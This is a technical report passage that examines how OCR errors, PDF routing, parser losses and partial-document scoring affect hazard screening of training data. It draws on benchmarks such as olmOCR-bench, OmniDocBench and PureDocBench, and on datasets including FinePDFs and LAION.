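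olmOCR-bench was designed to avoid this problem. It has about 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on 1,400 PDF pages, such as whether a phrase is present or a page number is absent. The same kind of check was used to train olmOCR 2. The overall score is the average of eight category scores, so each category counts equally however many pages it has.

The project's code repository and the ACL paper give slightly different results for olmOCR 2:

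| Category | Material | Repository | ACL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checks | Output free of loops and stray characters | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Headers and footers | Academic PDFs | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Tables | Academic PDFs | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Multi-column pages | Academic PDFs | 83.7 | 83.1 |
| arXiv maths | Papers with LaTeX sources | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Old maths scans | Public-domain textbooks | 82.3 | 80.8 |
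| Long tiny text | Dictionaries and other small print | 81.9 | 83.0 |
| Old scans | Historical letters and typewritten documents | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| **Overall** | | **82.4** | **82.3** |

Poznanski and colleagues give a margin of 1.1 points on the repository's overall score, so the two totals agree. Both sources report a poor result on old scans, and other systems do little better. In the ACL comparison, Chandra has the highest score on old scans at 50.4, while DeepSeek-OCR scores 33.3 and MinerU 2.5 scores 33.7.

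A model with a score of 48 may still read most characters correctly. If it got each character wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would copy a 40-character phrase without a mistake only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45), and would fail more than half of any tests that required the exact phrase. It could also get that score by transcribing half of the passages perfectly and losing the others. Transcripts with scattered errors would be much more useful to a hazard filter than transcripts with half the passages lost, and a developer has to read some of them to find out which kind the model produces.

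The headers and footers category also needs care because a model passes its checks by leaving out text that a screening team would want to keep. Nanonets-OCR2 scores 32.1 in that category. Its overall score of 69.5 is 12.9 points below olmOCR 2's, but the gap falls to about 5.6 points if the category is left out of the average.

Newer models score higher than olmOCR 2 on tables and formulas. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 90.5 on olmOCR-bench for the team's own 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 90.2 for Infinity-Parser2-Pro, 90.1 for LightOnOCR-3 and 83.1 for olmOCR 2. These figures average only the three categories with tables or formulas, so they can't be compared with the 82.4. In a separate comparison that used all eight categories and combined the team's own tests with published scores, OCRia-1 led by 0.3 points. Old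 scans remain among the model's weakest cases.

### OmniDocBench and PureDocBench

OmniDocBench covers a wider range of documents. Ouyang (2025), in *OmniDocBench*, presented the first version, with nine sources that ranged from academic papers to handwritten notes and crowded newspaper pages. Version 1.6 has 1,651 pages of ten types and includes a set of especially complex layouts. Its overall score combines three measures:

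overall = [(1 − normalised edit distance of the text) × 100 + CDM + TEDS] ÷ 3

CDM (character detection matching) compares the symbols in rendered formulas. TEDS (tree-edit-distance similarity) compares the structure and contents of tables. The benchmark also measures reading order but leaves it out of the overall score, so a model can rank first even if it puts paragraphs in the wrong order.

The best models now have very similar scores. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* lists TeleOCR at 96.87, Xiaomi's own model at 96.83 and OvisOCR2 at 96.58. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the benchmark's pages and annotations changed between releases, so scores from different versions should not be compared. *FinixDoc* (2026), which presents a model for financial documents, describes version 1.5 as mainly a test of fairly clean, digital pages.

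An overall score that averages text, formulas and tables can also hide poor transcription of ordinary prose. On Wild-OmniDocBench, a version of OmniDocBench with pages captured by camera, HunyuanOCR-1.5 and Logics-Parsing-v2 have similar overall scores (77.62 and 77.10), but their text edit distances are 0.20 and 0.40. Logics-Parsing-v2 has twice as much error in the text, which is offset in the overall score by its better results on formulas and tables. A developer screening typewritten manuals should compare the text distances and ignore the overall score.

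*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports much lower results on its benchmark, PureDocBench. The benchmark has 1,475 new pages generated from code, partly to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Each page comes in a clean version, a version with simulated damage such as ageing or photocopying, and a real capture, such as a phone photo or a screenshot compressed by social media software. The best of 58 models released up to September 2026 averaged 79.69, and the mean across all 58 was 63.84. Compared with the clean versions, scores fell by an average of 3.34 points on the simulated damage and 11.61 on the real captures.

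Some models score very differently on the two benchmarks. OvisOCR2 scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench but 81.53 on PureDocBench's clean pages. The model in the *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* report scored 93 on scanned and photographed OmniDocBench pages but 54.24 on PureDocBench's real captures. olmOCR 2 scored 69.36 on the clean pages and 56.10 on the real captures. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of document, and developers may have tuned their models to the better-known one. Language models wrote PureDocBench's pages, so real archives may be easier or harder to transcribe.

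### Mistakes that classical OCR makes

A classical engine usually fails by misreading shapes, and many of its mistakes are easy to recognise. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (Mei, Islam and colleagues, 2016) compared OCR text from a 1907 book on British birds with a corrected version. About 3% of the 84,492 words were wrong. The engine had read "yellowish" as "j^ellowish" and "Lanius", the Latin name for a group of shrikes, as "Lioiiits".

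These mistakes differ from human typing errors. Around 80% of the words people mistype are one change away from the correct word, but only about a quarter of the wrong words in the bird book were. Half were two changes away, often because the engine had split one letter into several or joined two together, as when it reads "ri" as "n". Many of the worst errors were in Latin names. This suggests that screening will have similar trouble, because biology and chemistry depend on long, unusual names that an engine can't easily check against a dictionary.

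Mei and colleagues list four steps at which errors arise:

- **Scanning:** poor paper, print or equipment leaves marks or gaps in the image.
- **Zoning:** the software divides the page into the wrong blocks or columns.
- **Segmentation:** it cuts a broken letter in two or merges letters that touch. If it misses a space, it also merges words, so a search for "sodium chloride" fails on "sodiumchloride".
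- **Classification:** it assigns the wrong character to a shape that it has cut out correctly.

Zoning errors can scramble the order of words on a page without changing any letters. Suppose a buffer recipe is in the left column and storage advice is in the right. An OCR engine that reads straight across both columns could produce "Dissolve 8 g of sodium keep the bottle at room chloride in distilled water temperature".

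### Mistakes that vision-language models make

VLM-based OCR usually produces fewer wrong characters, but more of its mistakes look like normal text. The best recent evidence is *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026), which tested 17 open-source systems on 175 pages from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The archive has more than three million pages, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies. The scans are purely black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. Because the archive is sensitive, the study used only systems that could run on the researchers' own computers.

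If a system accepted free-form instructions, the team told it to preserve spelling, dates and numbers, not to invent missing text, and to mark unreadable words as illegible. Before scoring, they removed formatting that models sometimes add, such as Markdown headings and HTML tags, but kept capital letters, accents and punctuation. They then calculated the CER and WER for each page. The table gives results for six of the systems.

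| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.19% | 9.38% | 11.82% | 18.78% |
| DocTR | Classical | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | OCR-specialised VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
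| Tesseract | Classical | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

Gardella and colleagues conclude that VLMs consistently beat the classical systems, but their figures support this only for the median WER. DocTR, a classical system, had a lower mean CER than Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, even though Qwen's median was less than a third of DocTR's. The means and medians differ so much because the VLMs transcribed most pages well and failed badly on a few, which a developer who looked only at the median would miss. If Qwen had a CER of 100% on about 17 of the 175 pages and 1.72% on the rest, its mean would be close to the reported 11.17%.

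The team then read the transcripts and found four recurring faults.

Models left out text at the beginning, middle or end of a page. Sometimes they repeated the same text in a loop instead, often after a long row of dots.

**Corrected spelling.** Models silently fixed mistakes in the original, though not reliably. Qwen corrected the misspelt "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged.

Most models wrote plausible words where damage had made the text unreadable, despite the instruction to mark those areas illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same area, which suggests that they were predicting likely words from language patterns learned in training. Some also added invented names to lists that were clearly legible.

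Models changed the meaning of some text by replacing one person's name with another's, or one country with another. In most of these cases the print was legible. The new word was often similar to the original in length and spelling, so the character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) hardly changed.

Missing passages raise the CER, but the other three faults may barely affect it. The second half of the study gives examples of the faults, such as a good VLM changing a legible name, but doesn't count how often each one occurred. The team also didn't test how the faults affect later software, so their relevance to hazard classifiers is an inference.

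Omissions can also be small and hard to notice on clean pages. In one PureDocBench example, Logics-Parsing-v2 dropped the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a chart of company ratings but kept the labels on either side and all three scores. A similar error in a recipe would leave one salt out of an otherwise complete list of ingredients.

### The errors that matter most for screening

An archivist and a hazard-screening team would rank these faults differently. Corrected spelling makes a historical record less faithful, but it probably helps a blocklist match a term. A wrong digit could ruin a procedure, yet a classifier could still easily identify the subject. Such an error matters more if the developer also trains a model on the transcript, or if reviewers use the transcript to judge how dangerous a page is.

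Lost passages are the most serious fault, and a developer should record them separately from the character error rate (CER). If a 3,000-character page loses a 300-character procedure, its CER is about 10%. A page with scattered misspellings can have the same CER and still be readable to a person.

**Technical names** should have a separate error count because a page contains few of them and they are strong clues to its subject. A VLM may replace a rare name with a more familiar one, such as "monopotassium phosphate" with "monosodium phosphate", and a spellchecker would not flag the change.

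**Tables** need a check of both the contents and position of each cell. Even OCRia-1, which leads the comparison in Rangapur and colleagues' report, reproduced only 485 of 1,820 tables perfectly on PulseBench-Tab, a benchmark of tables in nine languages. Its median score was 0.95 out of 1, so many of the imperfect tables had only small faults. The report's checklist for auditing training pages is a useful guide to errors such as values in the wrong row or column, headers over the wrong columns, superscripts detached from their numbers, and long tables that stop early or repeat.

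**Reading order** matters when a classifier relies on context to recognise a procedure. If a transcript contains every step but mixes them with text from a neighbouring column, its edit distance could be high or low, depending on how the benchmark matches blocks of text. It is safer to check directly whether selected steps appear in order.

Invented text can cause a false alarm on a harmless page. It can also fill a gap where real text should be, so that the transcript has a normal length and nobody notices that text is missing.

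### Estimating the error rate on a particular collection

A benchmark average applies to the benchmark's own mix of pages. If 70% of a collection were old scans and 30% were pages of tables, olmOCR 2's category scores would give a weighted average of about 59, well below 82.4:

(0.7 × 47.7) + (0.3 × 84.9) ≈ 58.9

Even this assumes that the scans resemble the Library of Congress documents in olmOCR-bench. The scans may be in another language, have worse print or contain more chemical names. A pass rate also can't be converted into a character error rate (CER), because a test may fail over a single letter or a missing page.

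The more reliable method is to transcribe a sample of the collection by hand. A developer could do this in five steps:

1. Sort the collection into groups, such as born-digital articles, old scans, slides and photographed manuals, and count the pages in each.
2. Pick pages at random from every group, with no more than two or three from one document, because its pages tend to share the same faults. Take extra pages from difficult groups and from harmless technical material with recipes, tables and long names.
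3. Ask two people to transcribe each page from the image, without looking at any OCR output, and a third to settle their differences. People who only correct an OCR transcript are more likely to overlook a fluent wrong word. They should keep printed misspellings, include headers and captions, and mark anything unreadable.
4. Remove formatting marks from both texts in the same way, then calculate the CER of each page. Keep the mean, the median and a list of the worst pages.
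5. Count lost passages, and check a list of targets on each page, such as chemical names, quantities with their units, table cells and pairs of steps in order.

The last step adapts a proposal by Gardella and colleagues, who suggest marking names, dates and other important facts in advance and scoring them separately. If a sample contains 400 chemical names and the OCR method gets 360 right, it scores 90% on chemical names, whatever its CER.

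Because the sample takes extra pages from difficult groups, a simple average would exaggerate the collection's error rate. The developer should weight each group by its share of the collection:

estimated error rate = sum over all groups of (share of pages × mean CER in the sample)

If 80% of pages are born-digital with a character error rate (CER) of 1%, 15% are old scans at 12% and 5% are slides at 8%, the estimated overall CER is 0.8% + 1.8% + 0.4% = 3%. The old scans contribute more than half of that, so they are the best place to try a different OCR method.

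Sample size limits how precise the result can be. Suppose 10 of 200 randomly chosen old scans have lost a passage. The estimated rate is 5%, with an approximate 95% margin of error given by:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.03

The true rate of pages with missing text is therefore probably between 2% and 8%, or 200,000 to 800,000 pages in a group of ten million scans. Even if a check of 300 pages found no missing text, the rate could still be about 1% (roughly 3 ÷ 300), or 100,000 pages.

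Automatic checks can cover many more pages than people can transcribe. For born-digital pages, Rangapur and colleagues compared each training transcript with the PDF's text layer to make sure nothing was missing. A screening team could do the same across its whole collection and retry any page where many words are absent. For scans without a text layer, the team can instead compare the lengths of transcripts from two OCR methods. If Tesseract finds 400 words on a page and a VLM returns 150, someone should look at the image.

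## Deciding which PDF files need OCR

Most PDFs on the web have a text layer, so a developer who ran OCR on all of them would spend most of the budget on pages that a parser could read. The usual solution is an OCR router, a classifier that uses little compute to decide whether a file needs OCR or can go to a parser. If the router wrongly sends a scanned manual to the parser, the transcript can be empty, and a hazard classifier would then score it as harmless.

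FinePDFs is a useful example because Hugging Face published the reasoning behind each step as well as the data. The dataset contains about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs, and developers already train models on it. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, describes a language model trained on the dataset's Italian portion. Hugging Face's account is dated 6 January 2025, which must be a misprint, because the team describes tests from May 2025 and cites papers from later that year. The PDF Association's *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) dates it to 6 January 2026.

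Hugging Face chose many of the steps by training small language models on different versions of the text and comparing their benchmark scores. This method favours text that is good for training, and some of the steps discard material that a hazard filter could use. These losses matter if the developer also trains on images of the same pages and relies on the cleaned text to screen them.

### Collecting complete files

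Until April 2025, Common Crawl truncated every file at 1 MB. In one crawl from 2023, this left 25.6% of PDFs incomplete, compared with about 2% of web pages. Scans are probably truncated more often than other PDFs because page images take up a lot of space. In a sample that Hugging Face labelled by hand, 36% of truncated files needed OCR (83 of 232), compared with 10% of complete ones (144 of 1,388).

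The team tried to download 303 million truncated files again from their original addresses. Many links were dead, but the team retrieved 162 million files, of which 137 million were PDFs. After adding the complete files from Common Crawl and removing exact duplicates and corrupt files, the team had about 1.29 billion PDFs.

A hazard filter placed after this step does not screen the corrupt files. Hugging Face says on the dataset card that it removed files with "critical or moderate parsing errors", but PDF software can often repair moderate errors and display the pages. A developer who renders PDFs as images should therefore apply the same exclusions to the image corpus or screen the repaired files separately.

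### How the router works

The PDF Association's *FAQ* on AI explains that the PDF format has no standard marker for scanned documents. A router therefore has to infer the kind of file from its contents. A scanned page may be one large picture or a stack of narrow strips. Other pages mix pictures with born-digital text, and many scans have an invisible text layer from earlier OCR.

Hugging Face took the idea of using OCR only where necessary from *CCpdf* (Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues, 2023), which describes a much smaller multilingual PDF collection built from Common Crawl. Hugging Face first tried three simple detection rules, but the results were unsatisfactory. It then trained a classifier on its labelled sample with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier uses seven features of the whole file and 15 features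 from each of eight randomly chosen pages.

The team kept a fifth of the labelled files for testing and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The XGBoost router scored 0.71 at finding files that need OCR, and a detector based on MinerU's rules scored 0.67. The router was also faster.

That lead is small. A fifth of the labelled sample would contain about 45 files that need OCR. A router that finds 32 of them and sends 13 others to OCR by mistake has an F1 score of 0.71. One that finds 30 and makes 15 such mistakes scores 0.67. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that the XGBoost router is more accurate.

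F1 also doesn't show how many scans the router misses. A score of 0.71 could mean that both precision and recall are 71%, or that recall is 90% and precision about 59%. Hugging Face set the router's threshold to find as many scans as its GPU budget allowed, but it doesn't report the recall at that threshold. If recall was 90%, and 10% of the roughly 1.16 billion complete files needed OCR, as in the labelled sample, the router would still have sent about 12 million scans to the text parser.

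Hugging Face's flow chart shows that 368.8 million files went to OCR and 918.5 million to the parser. About 131 million of the OCR files were PDFs that the team had downloaded again and sent to OCR without using the router. The router therefore sent about 238 million of the complete files to OCR, or 21%. If only 10% needed OCR, at least half of the files the router sent there had a usable text layer. Running OCR on those files takes extra compute, but it is the safer mistake for screening, because OCR can also read text in the pictures of a born-digital file.

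Hugging Face has released the labelled sample, so other teams could use it to train or test their own routers. They should add files from their own collections, particularly old technical manuals, because the sample's 227 files that need OCR can't cover every kind of scan.

### One decision per file or per page

Hugging Face's router makes one decision for the whole file. This works well when all the pages are alike, but a PDF can combine pages from different sources. For example, a born-digital report may end with a scanned appendix, and the router's random sample of eight pages may not include any of it.

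If a file has *N* pages and *k* of them are scans, the chance that a sample of eight contains no scans is:

P(no scans in the sample) = C(N − k, 8) ÷ C(N, 8)

C(N, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight pages from *N*. For a 100-page report with an eight-page scanned appendix, the chance that the sample includes no scanned pages is 50%. With a single scanned page, it is 92%. Even if the sample includes one page from the eight-page appendix, the other seven pages may lead the router to choose the text parser. The hazard filter then receives 92 pages of text and nothing from the appendix.

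Routing page by page would send only the appendix to OCR. The table compares the two approaches on five kinds of file.

| File | One decision per file | One decision per page |
|---|---|---|
| Scan throughout | OCR on every page | OCR on every page |
| Born-digital report with a scanned appendix | Appendix probably missing | OCR on the appendix |
| Scanned manual with a born-digital cover | OCR on every page | Text layer for the cover, OCR for the rest |
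| Born-digital page with a photographed table | Table missing if the file goes to the parser | Table missing unless the router also checks for pictures |
| Scan with a poor hidden text layer | May keep the old transcript | May keep the old transcript unless the router checks its quality |

Page-level routing takes more work because the software has to examine every page, but a parser has to open the pages of a born-digital file anyway. For hazard screening, a developer could use this procedure:

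1. Extract the text layer of every page, and count the characters and recognisable words.
2. Run OCR on pages with little text or mostly nonsense.
3. On the remaining pages, measure how much of the area is covered by pictures, and run OCR on the large ones.
4. Combine the OCR output with any text layer, and put the pages back in order before scoring the document.

The third step may be difficult at scale. Hugging Face left a similar measurement from Docling out of its router because it took too long to compute. A developer who can't run it on every file could start with those whose existing text suggests chemistry or biology, though this would miss files whose text doesn't indicate their subject.

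The fourth step is needed because sentences and tables can continue across page breaks. For this reason, the PDF Association advises AI developers not to process pages in isolation. It also warns that OCR can miss very small or faint text, so OCR output should supplement a good text layer, not replace it.

### What the text parser leaves out

Hugging Face used Docling to extract text from the 918.5 million files that didn't go to OCR. It had compared seven parsers by training small models on their output, and Docling's text gave the best results. To save time, the team ran only Docling's layout model and used PyMuPDF for the tables.

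#### Text in pictures

This version of Docling can't read text stored as pixels. If a born-digital laboratory handbook includes a photograph of a recipe card, the transcript may contain the caption but none of the recipe. Hugging Face lists this among the dataset's limitations. The loss can affect any file on this path, even one the router classified correctly, because a file with a text layer can also have text in its pictures.

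#### Tables

The layout model first had to recognise a region as a table. PyMuPDF then used rules to find the rows and columns, but it often misaligned columns or lost headers, and some tables disappeared completely.

Hugging Face tested four ways of handling tables: leaving them alone, cleaning them, removing the faulty ones and removing all of them. Removing every table gave the best benchmark results, but it also deletes every recipe printed as a table. Hugging Face suspected that this option scored best partly because only two of its tests required a model to understand tables, so it chose the second-best option and cleaned the faulty ones.

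Cleaning still leaves some tables with values in the wrong places, so a hazard filter may be unable to match quantities to ingredients.

#### Labels in diagrams

Some diagrams store their labels as characters, which Docling extracts as "picture annotations". Those from charts were often just isolated numbers and letters, so Hugging Face removed annotations that contained too few letters. It used this ratio:

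alphabetic ratio = letters ÷ all characters

The final pipeline dropped annotations with a ratio of 0.8 or less. If the four ingredients of the buffer recipe from the first section appeared as separate labels in a diagram, all of them would fall below that limit, counting spaces as characters:

| Label | Letters | Characters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 g sodium chloride | 15 | 19 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 g potassium chloride | 18 | 24 | 0.75 |
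| 1.44 g disodium phosphate | 18 | 25 | 0.72 |
| 0.24 g monopotassium phosphate | 23 | 30 | 0.77 |

The label "disodium phosphate" without an amount has a ratio of 0.94, so it would stay. The rule can therefore remove a complete recipe from a diagram while keeping a simple list of ingredients. Hugging Face also tried limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and found little difference in the benchmark results. A limit of 0.4 would keep all four labels, but the simplest solution is to run the hazard classifier before removing any annotations.

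#### Other information in the file

The PDF Association criticises Hugging Face's account for omitting several other sources of information. Tagged PDFs, for example, contain labels that mark headings, tables and reading order, and may include alt text for pictures. Metadata can give a document's title and keywords. PDFs can also contain attached files and comments.

A filter can use a PDF's metadata even when the model trains on page images and doesn't receive that metadata. For example, a scanned manual with no text layer may still have an informative title in its metadata. Attachments need a separate check because they can be whole documents, and a parser that reads only the pages will skip them.

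### Failed pages and invented text in the OCR output

For the other 368.8 million files, Hugging Face used RolmOCR, an end-to-end model similar to olmOCR. It chose RolmOCR after comparing several models on public benchmarks in May 2025, partly because RolmOCR was reasonably fast.

The flow chart also shows how many files failed on each path:

| Method | Files sent (millions) | Files extracted (millions) | Files that failed (millions) |
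|---|---|---|---|
| RolmOCR | 368.79 | 318.20 | 50.59 (13.7%) |
| Docling | 918.54 | 909.77 | 8.78 (1.0%) |

Hugging Face doesn't explain why these files failed. The high rate for RolmOCR matters because many of the files it processes are scans with no other source of text. A developer who trains on page images should exclude any failed file from the image corpus until another method extracts its text. Otherwise, a pipeline copied from FinePDFs could leave tens of millions of files unscreened.

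The team also removed individual pages from successfully processed files if RolmOCR failed on them, repeated itself or reached its token limit. The limit was about 8,100 tokens per page, including up to 2,048 for the image, which left roughly 6,000 for the transcript. A page of very dense print or a large table could exceed this. If one page of a 50-page manual is missing, the document will still look normal to a classifier that receives only the combined text.

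#### Finding invented text

While reading samples of the output, the team noticed that RolmOCR sometimes invented text on pages that were blank or mostly graphics. In one case, it produced three paragraphs about networks and modern society from a page with only decorative handwriting. The problem affected about 0.1% of pages.

All the invented passages that the team noticed began with "The" in a recognisable pattern. The team searched for transcripts that began this way and ran a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on those pages only. If the model judged that a page was blank or contained only graphics, the team deleted the page's transcript. This took much less compute than checking every page.

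The search could only find invented text that began in the expected way. It would miss an invented sentence in the middle of a real page, and Hugging Face warns that other hallucinations may remain. The 0.1% figure is therefore an estimate of one kind of error, not of RolmOCR's overall hallucination rate.

Deleting these transcripts keeps invented text out of the training data, but it can also leave real text unscreened. The second model might classify a page with a large diagram and a few small labels as graphics only, and the hazard filter would then never receive the labels. A screening team should run a different OCR method on pages with graphics and discard only blank pages.

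### Cleaning, language labels and duplicates

Hugging Face removed page numbers and repeated headers and footers from the text. Its software compared the lines at the top and bottom of each page, treated all digits as the same, and deleted patterns that appeared on enough pages. This improved the training text, but it can remove a manual's title from the top of each page, as olmOCR 2's rule on headers can.

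The team next identified the language of each document. The language classifier worked poorly on tables and pages full of symbols, so the team temporarily removed the tables and left out the pages with many symbols. Documents whose language the classifier couldn't identify with enough confidence were labelled "unknown", a group that contains 17.1 million documents and about 48 billion tokens in the finished dataset. Chemistry texts may be more likely than most to end up in this group because they contain many formulas and numbers, and a developer who screens only the English part would miss any that did.

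Hugging Face then removed duplicates. Deleting exact copies reduced the number of English documents from 582.7 million to 363.7 million. After a spam filter, removing near-duplicates reduced it from 313.4 million to 206.9 million. The hazard classifier therefore doesn't have to score the same document repeatedly.

However, the duplicates remain in the original collection. If a developer screens the cleaned text and then builds an image corpus from the original PDFs, it must also remove every exact copy of each document it rejected. Near-duplicates need their own scores because one version of a manual may contain an appendix that another lacks.

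### Scoring only the beginning and end

Hugging Face used several classifiers to measure qualities such as educational value. A large language model scored about 300,000 samples, and the team trained smaller classifiers to reproduce its scores. A developer building a hazard classifier could easily copy the team's method for processing long documents.

Each classifier scored the first 2,048 tokens of a document. If the document was long enough, it also scored the last 2,048 and kept the higher score. Hugging Face's account gives the minimum length for a second score as 10,000 characters, but the code published with its *FinePDFs-Edu classifier (anp_Deva)* uses 20,000. The dataset preview agrees with the code, since it includes an eight-page ordinance of 15,377 characters with only one score for each quality. According to the code, the classifier used at most the first 10,000 characters, so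 it never scored the ordinance's last three pages.

The preview also includes a 36-page manual for a ceramic hob, which has 42,969 characters and two scores for each quality. The code takes up to 10,000 characters from each end and then shortens both passages to the token limit. If Hugging Face used the same code for this manual, the classifiers skipped at least 22,969 characters, or 53% of the text, including all of pages 12 to 29.

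For a document of more than 4,096 tokens, the maximum share that receives a score is:

share scored = 4,096 ÷ length in tokens

The classifier would score only 10% of a 40,960-token laboratory manual. It would miss a buffer recipe halfway through, however accurate the OCR was. Taking the higher of the two passages' scores wouldn't help because neither passage would contain the recipe.

Many documents are long enough for this to matter. In a tokenised copy of *FinePDFs-Edu*, the subset that Hugging Face selected for educational value, about 24% of the 18.2 million English documents exceed 4,096 tokens, and these contain most of the text. Even if the classifiers had scored every token of the shorter documents, at least 52% of all tokens would fall outside the two passages. The 52% figure is approximate because the copy uses a different tokenizer and the full dataset may have a different mix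 of lengths.

The method makes more sense for judging educational quality than for finding hazardous content, because quality often stays fairly similar throughout a document, while a hazardous procedure may take up one page of an otherwise harmless book. The first pages often contain a title, a table of contents and general warnings, and the last may contain references or an index. These pages could show that a whole manual is about a dangerous subject, but they are less likely to show that a general textbook contains one hazardous procedure.

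A hazard classifier should score every part of a document and keep the highest score. For the 40,960-token manual, this means scoring 20 passages instead of two.

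## Finding text in web images, slides and screenshots

Without OCR, a hazard filter can score only the caption or alt text of a web image. Developers train VLMs on very large numbers of these images. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two VLMs, describes a starting pool of more than 10 billion image-caption pairs. Running OCR on every image in such a pool would waste a lot of compute on pictures without text, so developers usually first identify the images that contain text, using a check that takes little compute, and run OCR only on those.

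### How many web images contain text

The best evidence comes from LAION, a family of public datasets that pair web images with captions from the same pages. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, checked 500 random pairs by hand and sorted them into five groups:

| What matches the caption | Text in the image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | None | 46.7% |
| The picture | Unrelated, such as a website's name | 9.8% |
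| The picture and the text | Related | 19.1% |
| Only the text, as on many book covers | Related | 20.7% |
| Nothing | Not recorded | 3.7% |

The three groups with text add up to 49.6%, with a sampling margin of about four percentage points either way.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran the text-reading model DeepSolo on about 1.99 billion images, nearly all of LAION-2B. The model found text in 1.08 billion of them, or 54.6%. When the images were grouped by similarity, the groups with the most text included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and PowerPoint slides.

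LAION isn't a random sample of the web, because its selection method favours images whose text matches their captions. Its makers kept an image-caption pair only if CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, gave it a score above about 0.28. Lin and colleagues tested how much this score depends on printed words by painting over the text in images. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, compared with 0.326 when they painted over randomly chosen areas instead. Ordinary photographs contain text less often. *Towards Models that Can See and Read* (2023) reports that Amazon's OCR service found text in about 38% of the photos in COCO, a research collection of everyday scenes.

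A VLM's training data may contain more text than LAION because developers add it on purpose. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) describes using PaddleOCR to pick text-rich images out of LAION-2B, and the GLM developers built a set of 220 million images to teach their models to read. Maini and colleagues instead wanted models to recognise objects, so they covered the text in each image, rescored the image against its caption and dropped the lowest-scoring half. This removed 95 of the 103 images in their sample whose captions matched only the text. Their method discards many pictures of text for reasons unrelated to safety, but it would be a poor choice for a model that has to read documents.

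### How little of the text captions repeat

Filtering captions can't replace OCR, because many captions don't repeat the words in their images. Of the LAION-2B images in which DeepSolo found text, 61% have a caption that shares at least one exact word with that text. (The paper's introduction gives over 90%, which doesn't agree with its own counts.) The captions of the other 420 million images contain none of the words DeepSolo found, at least in the same spelling.

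Even where the two overlap, the caption may contain very little of the text. Lin and colleagues measured overlap as a share of the caption, but a hazard filter depends on a different ratio:

share of the caption found in the image = shared words ÷ different words in the caption

share of the image's text found in the caption = shared words ÷ different words in the image

When an image had text, on average 28% of the words in its caption also appeared in the image, or 56% if near-matches count. Neither figure measures how much of the image's text a filter would receive from the caption. Suppose a slide has 50 different words, including "buffer" and "preparation", and its alt text is "Week 3, buffer preparation". Half of the words in the alt text appear on the slide, but they make up only 4% of the slide's different words. If an image has 100 different words, a ten-word caption can repeat at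 most a tenth of them.

DeepSolo also performed poorly on images with more than 100 words. These make up about 2% of the dataset, or about 40 million images, and are the most likely to contain a complete procedure.

### Images from PDF files

Some image datasets also draw on PDFs. *MINT-1T* (2024) describes a public dataset of a trillion text tokens and 3.4 billion images, including material from 24 million PDFs. It keeps text and images in their original order, so a model can learn how they relate. The developers of GLM-4.5V used the dataset, and *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) lists it among its model's sources.

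MINT-1T doesn't store whole PDF pages as pictures. PyMuPDF extracts the text layer and any images embedded in the page, and the software places each image next to the nearest block of text. The team excluded pages without text, files larger than 50 MB and files longer than 50 pages. The effect on a hazardous document depends on how its author made it:

- The dataset leaves out a scanned manual with no text layer, so a model can't learn from it there.
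- A short scanned manual with an invisible text layer from earlier OCR passes the test for text. Its page scans probably enter the dataset as embedded images, next to the old transcript.
- A born-digital handbook with a photographed recipe card contributes its ordinary text as characters and the recipe only as a picture.

Most of the dataset's PDFs are scientific, and the team relaxed its limit on long, narrow images to keep figures and tables from these documents. Such images are useful for training, but a text filter would miss quantities shown in them.

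The team ran a detector for "not safe for work" images and discarded a whole document if any image in it was flagged. A developer could apply the same rule to OCR text and discard any document with a hazardous transcript from one of its figures. This would be easy to add because the team publishes text and image links instead of images. Developers have to download the images anyway, and can run OCR on the full-size files before making smaller copies for training.

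Other datasets contain pictures of whole pages. For Llama 3, Meta rendered document pages as images and paired each one with text from the source or a document parser, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The MiniCPM-V 4.5 developers similarly turned web pages into images. In these cases the developer already has the text, so a text filter can score it without OCR.

### Detecting text before reading it

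A text detector only locates text, by drawing a box around each word or line in an image. A recogniser then transcribes the contents of each box. Some systems first run a simpler classifier that estimates only whether the image contains text.

Maini and colleagues estimate that detecting text takes about a tenth of the compute of an earlier filter that recognised the text and compared it with the caption. If detection takes one unit of compute per image and recognition takes ten, running recognition on 100 images takes 1,000 units. If 54.6% of them contain text, running detection on all 100 and recognition only on those with text takes 100 + 546 = 646 units. This saves only about a third of the compute because so many web images contain text.

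The number of boxes gives a rough word count, so a developer could save more by skipping images with only a few words, but the limit would have to be low. The four ingredients of the buffer recipe and their amounts come to 16 words, counting each "g" as one, so a rule that skipped images with fewer than 20 boxes would miss them.

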